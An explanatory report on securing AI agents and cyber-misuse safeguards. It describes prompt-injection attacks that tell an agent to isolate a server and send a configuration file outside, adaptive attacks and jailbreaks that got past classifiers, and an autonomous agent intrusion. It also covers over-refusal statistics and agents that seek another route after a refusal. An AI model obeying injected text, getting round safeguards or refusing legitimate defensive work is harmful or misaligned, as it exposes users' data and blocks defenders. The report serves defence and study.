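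Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that sorts alerts, for example, needs to read logs but not to delete them.

A reference monitor checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. It should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough for people to verify. With an agent, the natural place for this check is the tool call, because the model only proposes the call and ordinary software either carries it out or blocks it.

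Information-flow labels are tags that record whether data is trusted and who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes on the restrictions of both. A summary of a trusted log and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chi may read one file and Ben, Chi and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chi may read a summary of both.

### One email and four requests

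Suppose an employee reports a suspicious email, and an analyst tells a response agent to investigate it and contain any infected machine. The email contains hidden text claiming that the payroll server is infected, with instructions to isolate the server and send its configuration file to an outside "support" address. The model treats the claim as true. The builder wrote the monitor's policy beforehand, and nothing in the email can change it.

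| The agent's request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for the sender's domain | Allow | The search reads internal data and changes nothing |
| Isolate the payroll server | Pass to an analyst | Isolation would stop a critical service, and the agent has read an untrusted email |
| Send the configuration file outside | Refuse | The recipient is not one of the file's permitted readers |
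| Note in the ticket that the email is harmless | Allow | Writing notes is part of the task |

The monitor doesn't have to recognise the hidden text. It would make the same decisions if the model had simply made a mistake.

A person decides whether to isolate the server, because always refusing would leave a real infection in place and always allowing it would let anyone who can email the company shut down its payroll. The decision about sending the file is easier, since nobody can undo a leak and this task never requires sending files outside. The policy works only if someone has recorded which servers are critical and who may read each file. One weakness, shown in the last row, is that the monitor permits the note even if it is false.

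### What CaMeL, FIDES and Progent track

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy allows or denies each tool call. In the example, the plan might be to extract the sender's domain, find the machines that contacted it and request their isolation. The email can't add a step that sends a file, but it could still supply a false domain.

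FIDES, from Microsoft, also labels data but lets the planning model choose one step at a time. It stores untrusted tool results in variables and shows the planner only their names (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The planner can pass a variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the planner opens the variable itself, its later requests count as untrusted, and the monitor refuses any that have serious consequences. A policy can exempt a yes-or-no answer, which carries too little information to hold a new instruction. Costa and colleagues did not test such restricted answers.

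*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that allow or forbid tool calls according to the tool's name and arguments, without tracking where data came from. It blocks any call that no rule allows. One rule might permit isolation only for machines whose names begin with "WS-". A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, software that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would permit anything the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect immediately.

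A team can add Progent to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require a different agent design. However, Progent can't detect whether the name "WS-14" came from a log or from the attacker's email.

### Protection and lost tasks on AgentDojo

The full AgentDojo benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and workplace messaging on Slack. Testers pair the tasks with hidden instructions and count both successful attacks and completed tasks.

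All three designs did well against attacks in their developers' own tests. Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even though the test automatically approved every change that widened the rules. FIDES allowed no real injections with its policies on, compared with 152 for a basic agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL also allowed none among the threats it was designed for. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used almost three times as many tokens.

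Costa and colleagues report that FIDES with GPT-4o completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent subject to the same policy checks. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. FIDES's completion rate was therefore about 34 percentage points lower than that of the basic agent without checks. The team also marked as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, an advantage that a SOC would not have.

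*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL and Progent using five models in the banking, travel and Slack settings. It tested them against AgentDojo's fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which a language model rewrote each injection up to six times based only on how often it succeeded. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, followed by the success rate of whichever attack worked better.

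| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 58.6% | 26.3% / 0.0% | 63.2% / 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 52.6% / 1.8% | 73.7% / 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% / 50.4% | 28.1% / 0.3% | 57.9% / 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 22.6% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 78.9% / 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 40.4% / 0.5% | 63.2% / 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but lowered task completion by 25 to 51 points, compared with 7 points in its developers' test. Progent lowered task completion by 4 to 11 points and let through somewhat more attacks.

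Two differences may explain CaMeL's larger loss. Its developers' figure comes from o3, a stronger planner than some of these models. Ma and colleagues also left out office work, where Costa and colleagues found that only 5% of tasks require the agent to choose its next step based on what it reads, compared with about 43% in both banking and Slack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's loss will shrink as models improve at planning and writing code. That is plausible, though in this test DeepSeek completed the most tasks without a defence and lost the most with CaMeL.

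Security investigations probably resemble the harder tasks, since each finding determines what to look at next. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark of more open-ended work, and nearly all defences that had earlier scored near-perfectly struggled on it. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on this benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. The fixed attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time. A SOC should therefore test such a system on its own investigations before relying on results from AgentDojo.

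The user's wording also affects the risk. The fixed attack succeeded against unprotected GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the request left the choice of action to outside content, such as "do the tasks on my list", and 43.3% of the time when the request specified everything. So "Isolate WS-14 if its logs show contact with this domain" is probably safer than "do what the ticket says".

### A new test of Progent

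Developers had tested these designs mostly against fixed attacks, which had also made many classifiers look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight tasks from each of three settings, paired each task with every hidden instruction for its setting, and repeated the study three times.

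To get the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action, the adaptive attack presented it as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

| | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
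| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The office tasks can't be used to judge whether it helps, because the model ignored the hidden instructions in them even without a defence.

The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording made the agent less likely to obey, which would mean that the result reflects a weak attack rather than a strong defence. They did not try the same attack on the unprotected agent, which would have tested this explanation. They also did not try attacks that use only permitted tools, or attacks optimised using the model's internal workings.

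With Progent, each task needed about 15 times as many model calls, and the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Some of that drop may come from having such a small model write the rules.

### What a working monitor still allows

A monitor can enforce its policy perfectly and still permit a harmful result. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model write an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. In a SOC, the most worrying case is an agent that closes an alert about a real attack, which a monitor may allow because closing alerts is part of the agent's job. A strict policy could forbid the agent from closing alerts after it has read untrusted data, but most of the evidence in a SOC is untrusted, so nearly every alert would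 go back to an analyst.

The policy can also be wrong. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested a system that fixes its policy before the agent reads any outside data. No attack succeeded when the researchers supplied correct policies, but adaptive attackers got through in around 10% of banking scenarios when a language model selected the policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing policies by hand as error-prone too.

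Labels have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as trusted. If an analyst copies text from an attacker's web page into a request, the system will treat it as the analyst's own words. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data that someone forgot to label as trusted.

Information can also leak without anyone sending it. For example, hidden text could make an agent look up the attacker's domain only if a confidential file contains a certain name. No part of the file leaves the network, but the attacker can tell whether it contains the name by seeing whether the lookup happened. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the kind of tracking FIDES uses ignores such implicit flows. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two comparable leaks in their own system.

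### Guidance from national cyber agencies

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends giving each agent the minimum privileges for its task and having a central component approve or deny each request as it arrives. A system that checks permissions only at start-up could let an agent keep access it should have lost.

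The guidance also recommends that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need human approval, such as system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. In one scenario, someone tells an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, and agents should have no write access to logs. Denying write access is especially important for a security agent, since the logs may hold the only evidence of an intrusion.

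The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out an agent that can isolate servers, and probably one that can close alerts by itself. The guidance covers agents in general, and the agencies don't explain how a SOC should apply that limit. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also issued interim advice, which includes having a way to halt an agent quickly.

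### The limits of human approval

Human approval can work very well when the reviewer is careful. When a person checked Progent's initial rules and every proposal to loosen them, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval.

Other studies suggest that people often approve actions they should refuse. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they came up approved 96 of the 238 (40%) that went beyond the task. In the first group of 94 participants, those who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who reviewed actions one by one.

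The number of requests makes this worse. In tests on AgentDojo, the system in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) needed an average of 0.75 approvals per ordinary task. At that rate, an agent handling 400 alerts a day would produce 300 approval requests. If a reviewer wrongly approves 40% of harmful requests and the decisions are independent, an attacker with three attempts has a 78% chance of getting at least one approved.

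Fatigue probably raises that error rate, but by how much is unclear. *Approve What, Exactly?* assumes an effect in its simulations but does not measure one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish rather than trust. It also notes that agents look for another route when a user refuses a request, which can lead to more requests.

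Reviewers also need to know what they are approving. In 31 of the incident reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to isolate "10.0.4.12" likewise omits the effect. A better prompt would identify the machine as the payroll server, show that the request followed an outside email, list any log entries that suggest an infection, and explain how to undo the isolation.

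A request may look harmless on its own but be dangerous in combination with earlier steps. For example, an agent might read customer records, compress them with other files and then ask to upload a "diagnostic archive". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that links each request to earlier steps and their combined consequence.

Ordinary software should assemble this information from the logs and the machine inventory, because a misled model may write a convincing but false reason for its request. A false explanation like this misled many analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial.

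## Model providers' classifiers against cyber misuse

A security team chooses its own filters, permissions and approval rules, but the model's provider applies safeguards before any of these. The provider usually can't tell who is asking, or whether a system's owner has agreed to a test, so it has to judge requests mainly by the text of the conversation.

Anthropic has described in detail how it uses classifiers against cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic at first offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers meant to stop attackers from using the model's hacking skills.

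### From request to fallback

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to the second stage. There, a separate language model trained as a classifier assesses the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. As with other filters that run a fast check first, a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the second stage.

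Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks it worries about most, and automatically generated attacks. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a cyber request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, fallbacks of all kinds, including those for biology and chemistry, occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. The classifiers therefore only need to stop attackers from getting help from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 wouldn't already provide.

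According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. A malware sample or a log entry could therefore trigger a block even if the analyst's question is harmless. A fallback keeps the work going, but developers who connect their own software to Claude have to set one up, or the blocked request stops.

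### Four categories of cyber request

After the events of June, Anthropic published the categories that it trains the classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses); developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
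| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public servers; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Log analysis; reverse engineering of malware | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Answering prohibited requests would help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders regularly do some of the same work, such as testing whether an intruder could evade detection. A high-risk dual-use request can be legitimate or criminal, depending on who makes it and whose permission they have. A classifier with access only to the conversation can't verify the requester's identity or permission.

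Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but not those that only top experts could. These two categories are difficult for a classifier to tell apart, because a request to examine code may look the same whether the flaw is easy or hard to find. The set of vulnerabilities Fable 5 should help find also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

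Fable 5.1 uses a simpler rule that allows searches for flaws in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. A classifier can easily tell the two apart, but the rule gives defenders less of an advantage with open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

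Suppose a provider receives a million requests related to cybersecurity, of which 1,000 are harmful. These invented error rates show what widening the margin might do:

| Margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5% of 1,000 = 50 | 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995 |
| Wide | 1% of 1,000 = 10 | 3% of 999,000 = 29,970 |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but blocks 24,975 more harmless ones, or about 624 for each additional harmful request stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those 40 requests could do, so a provider has more reason to accept false blocks as its models become more capable. Users noticed the false blocks immediately. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy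 for launch".

The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only allows requests that the margin would have blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one lets the user work as if the safeguards weren't there. The margin helps most when a jailbreak makes a request look only slightly safer than it is. A very harmful request could still get through if the jailbreak completely disguises its subject.

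Anthropic's launch tests found no universal jailbreak. SC Media reports that participants in a bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each limited to a specific task. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could go back whenever the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, although most of the tasks were simple.

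An outside partner also tried single harmful requests, alone and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

### Release, suspension and return in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past its safeguards and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. He spoke to the treasury secretary later that day.

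On 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. That evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the US government disagree about how much the company knew and whether it cooperated. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the official letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). A senior official called the controls "a last resort"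 after hours of asking for cooperation, according to the privacy association IAPP.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

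The 99% figure applies to a technique that Anthropic had already studied, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a variation. Anthropic also reports that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Amazon's technique had gotten past the old ones, so safeguards with that rating can still have gaps.

### Could weaker models have done the same?

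Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

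Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. In July, the export-control official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

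More than 80 security executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic, by contrast, considers Mythos 5 better at such work than any other model. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help from AI models.

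Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were of little use to attackers. It doesn't settle the officials' concern, which seems to have been about the stronger model behind the safeguards, because testing weaker models on the same easy flaws can't show whether the technique would also have worked on harder ones. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and the officials quoted in these accounts gave no counterexample.

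Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work is somewhat generous, though. The company classifies exploit development as high-risk, and Fable 5 was supposed to block it. Even so, a short demonstration may be far from a usable attack.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Ratings depend on four axes and run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below.

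| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
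| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can't lower this level, but they can raise it, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find or use.

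Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), the logging-library flaw mentioned earlier. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021 would be rated severe, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is public and attackers can find it with any scanner.

Comparing a jailbreak with available tools makes sense because the harm it adds depends on what attackers could do without it. A scale that ignored those tools might give a high rating to a jailbreak that only produced textbook material, and could lead providers to block everyday defensive work. Other people can also check the comparison by trying the same task with other tools.

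The comparison can mislead reviewers who look only at the first example. A researcher may test a bypass on an easy task, and if weaker models can do the same task, scoring stops before anyone considers how broadly the technique works. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0. That rating may be right, but confirming it would require trying the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. The rule also favours the argument Anthropic had just made to the government, so outside reviewers should apply it as well.

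A bigger problem is that the baseline rises with every release. Once several companies offer models that can write dangerous exploits, each could say that a jailbreak of its own model gives attackers nothing new because they can use the other models. Even if every rating were correct, attackers would be much better off than before, and no company would have a strong reason to act first.

Two tools that can find the same flaw may also differ greatly in speed and cost. The top score for capability gain covers help that significantly speeds up experts, but a test that checks only whether weaker models can find the flaw would miss this difference. In the Log4Shell example, the flaw is easy to detect today, but some systems may still be unpatched, and a jailbreak that made attacking them much cheaper could do real harm. Reviewers should therefore compare the whole attack, including its scale and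 cost, with what existing tools can do.

### Safeguards on later models

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with a wider safety margin because the underlying model had become better at cyberattacks. In one test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which left out some of the browser's usual defences, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221, and Opus 5, a model below the Mythos class, in 131.

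Despite the wider margin, Anthropic expected significantly fewer false blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Better classifiers could explain this, as could the decision to allow searches for flaws in source code. The classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so the test can no longer reveal remaining gaps. The system card reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, but this does not rule out less severe ones.

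*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that the safeguards also lowered Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench score by about five points by interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. It adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. If this is generally true, a block could make an agent less secure, because an older model takes over its task.

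In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic keeps the division between a public model with strong safeguards and a restricted one. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, but offensive cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. One likely reason is that Opus 5 is already quite good at writing exploits.

OpenAI combines similar layers. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, OpenAI allowed defensive tasks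 such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation.

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on the model's internal activity and the conversation, and looks for abuse afterwards. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% that Astra didn't refuse isn't comparable with the 5.4% attack success rate against Fable 5, because the companies used different attacks and OpenAI's figure appears to cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra to respond differently to users flagged as potentially high-risk.

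### Misuse spread across many requests

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time can miss an attack divided among several sessions or accounts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that such a classifier can also miss a stolen account key, because each request made with the key may look ordinary. If someone used an accounting firm's key to send hundreds of questions about other companies' servers, each question might be harmless, but the sudden change in how the key was used would be suspicious.

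To detect such patterns, a provider has to keep past requests. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days when it launched the models, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, had trouble accepting this. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks and signs of stolen credentials.

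The system entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

Warnings go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and Anthropic's employees don't need to see the data. This suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to stop the thief and can check whether its own staff made the requests. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer would have to report itself.

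Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. An attacker might avoid detection by working slowly enough to outlast the window, or by splitting the work among providers so that each sees only part of it.

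## Refusals of legitimate security work and verified access

A provider that sets a wide safety margin accepts that it will block some harmless requests. Many of these come from defenders, who use the same commands, code and vocabulary as attackers. An analyst who finds an unknown program on a server needs to know how it restarts after a reboot, and someone writing such a program might ask the same question in the same words.

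The text of a request seldom proves whether a defender or an attacker wrote it, because anyone can type "I'm on the security team", and attackers do. Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* describes an August 2026 analysis in which Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, examined prompt logs from attackers' own computers. Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated tricks in the logs.

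### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals using 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. An automated search of the answers for typical refusal phrases found 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Of the three models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

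| Type of prompt | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an offensive term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without an offensive term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

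The models in Campbell and colleagues' study were probably reacting to how closely a whole request resembled a harmful one. The researchers call offensive vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but the 11 terms on their list were probably only a small part of that resemblance. Their percentages imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the terms, and that about 255 of the 291 refusals were of prompts with none. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. A classifier that used only the listed terms and statements of authorisation had an AUC of 0.57, barely better than chance (0.5), while one that used embeddings of the prompts reached 0.83.

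The most surprising result is that models refused students who claimed authorisation, by mentioning the contest or their defending team, more often than those who didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them. Alternatively, students may have explained themselves mainly when a request looked suspicious.

To separate these explanations, the team rewrote the prompts to remove the statements of authorisation, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the original comparison, but the figures imply only about 130 prompts and about ten fewer refusals. Some results might have changed by chance even if the models had answered the original prompts again, and the paper doesn't describe a control for this. The refusal rate was 50% for prompts with both an offensive term and a statement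 of authorisation, but this appears to be five prompts out of ten.

The Talos logs are compatible with the finding that claiming permission backfires, since a claim can work for many attackers and still raise the average refusal rate. Both findings suggest that a typed claim is a poor basis for deciding whom to help.

### Errors in counting refusals

Three of the researchers checked the software's labels on 200 answers. The software had counted 100 as refusals, while a majority of the researchers counted 70. The two sets of labels matched on 160 answers, so the software wrongly labelled 35 answers as refusals and missed five real ones. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds. But if those error rates held across the whole dataset, the mistakes would nearly cancel out and the overall refusal rate would be about 12.3%.

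The differences between tasks are less reliable because the software counted any answer containing phrases such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" as a refusal. A helpful answer about malware could easily contain the first phrase, and advice on hardening might recommend disabling a service that "could be used for" an attack. This may partly explain why hardening, which is purely protective work, had the highest refusal rate.

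The study is good evidence that models from 2024 often refused legitimate security work, but its refusal rates don't describe current products. Those models refused mostly because of their own training, but today a provider's separate classifiers can also block a request before the model answers. The paper also reports no link between refusals and the teams' scores, so it doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the defence.

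### Hugging Face's investigation

A clearer example of harm comes from Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents. A malicious dataset let the agents run code on a machine that processed data for the platform. They then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

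Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the agents had done, and first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attackers' control servers.

The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Analysis agents using this model reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company.

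This work closely matches log analysis and reverse engineering of malware, which Anthropic lists as benign uses that its classifiers should allow. Hugging Face didn't name the models that blocked its requests, so they may not have included Claude. The case still shows why a list of permitted tasks is not enough, because this harmless investigation required the model to read harmful attack code.

The same difference may explain why Campbell and colleagues recorded no refusals for log analysis. A student asking how to search a log gives the model far less suspicious text than an investigator submitting thousands of an attacker's commands.

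Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered the attack. In August, the evaluation group METR reported on its investigation of the agents, which belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The case is strong evidence that guardrails can obstruct a real investigation, but it isn't an example of criminals gaining an advantage from an unrestricted model.

### The case for strict safeguards

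Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The strongest reason for such measures is how capable the models have become. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities in OpenAI's tests and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same research software. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited the new model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could greatly increase cyberattacks.

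Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, a Cisco Talos post, that restrictive models slow incident response while adversaries work without such limits. Attackers who can run a capable open-weight model do avoid those limits. But the attackers in the Talos logs claimed to have permission, which would be pointless with a model that never refused. At least some attackers therefore still use models with safeguards, and better safeguards could stop or delay them.

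As with jailbreaks, the value of a refusal depends on what attackers could do with other tools. If an open-weight model can already do a task, blocking that task mostly inconveniences defenders.

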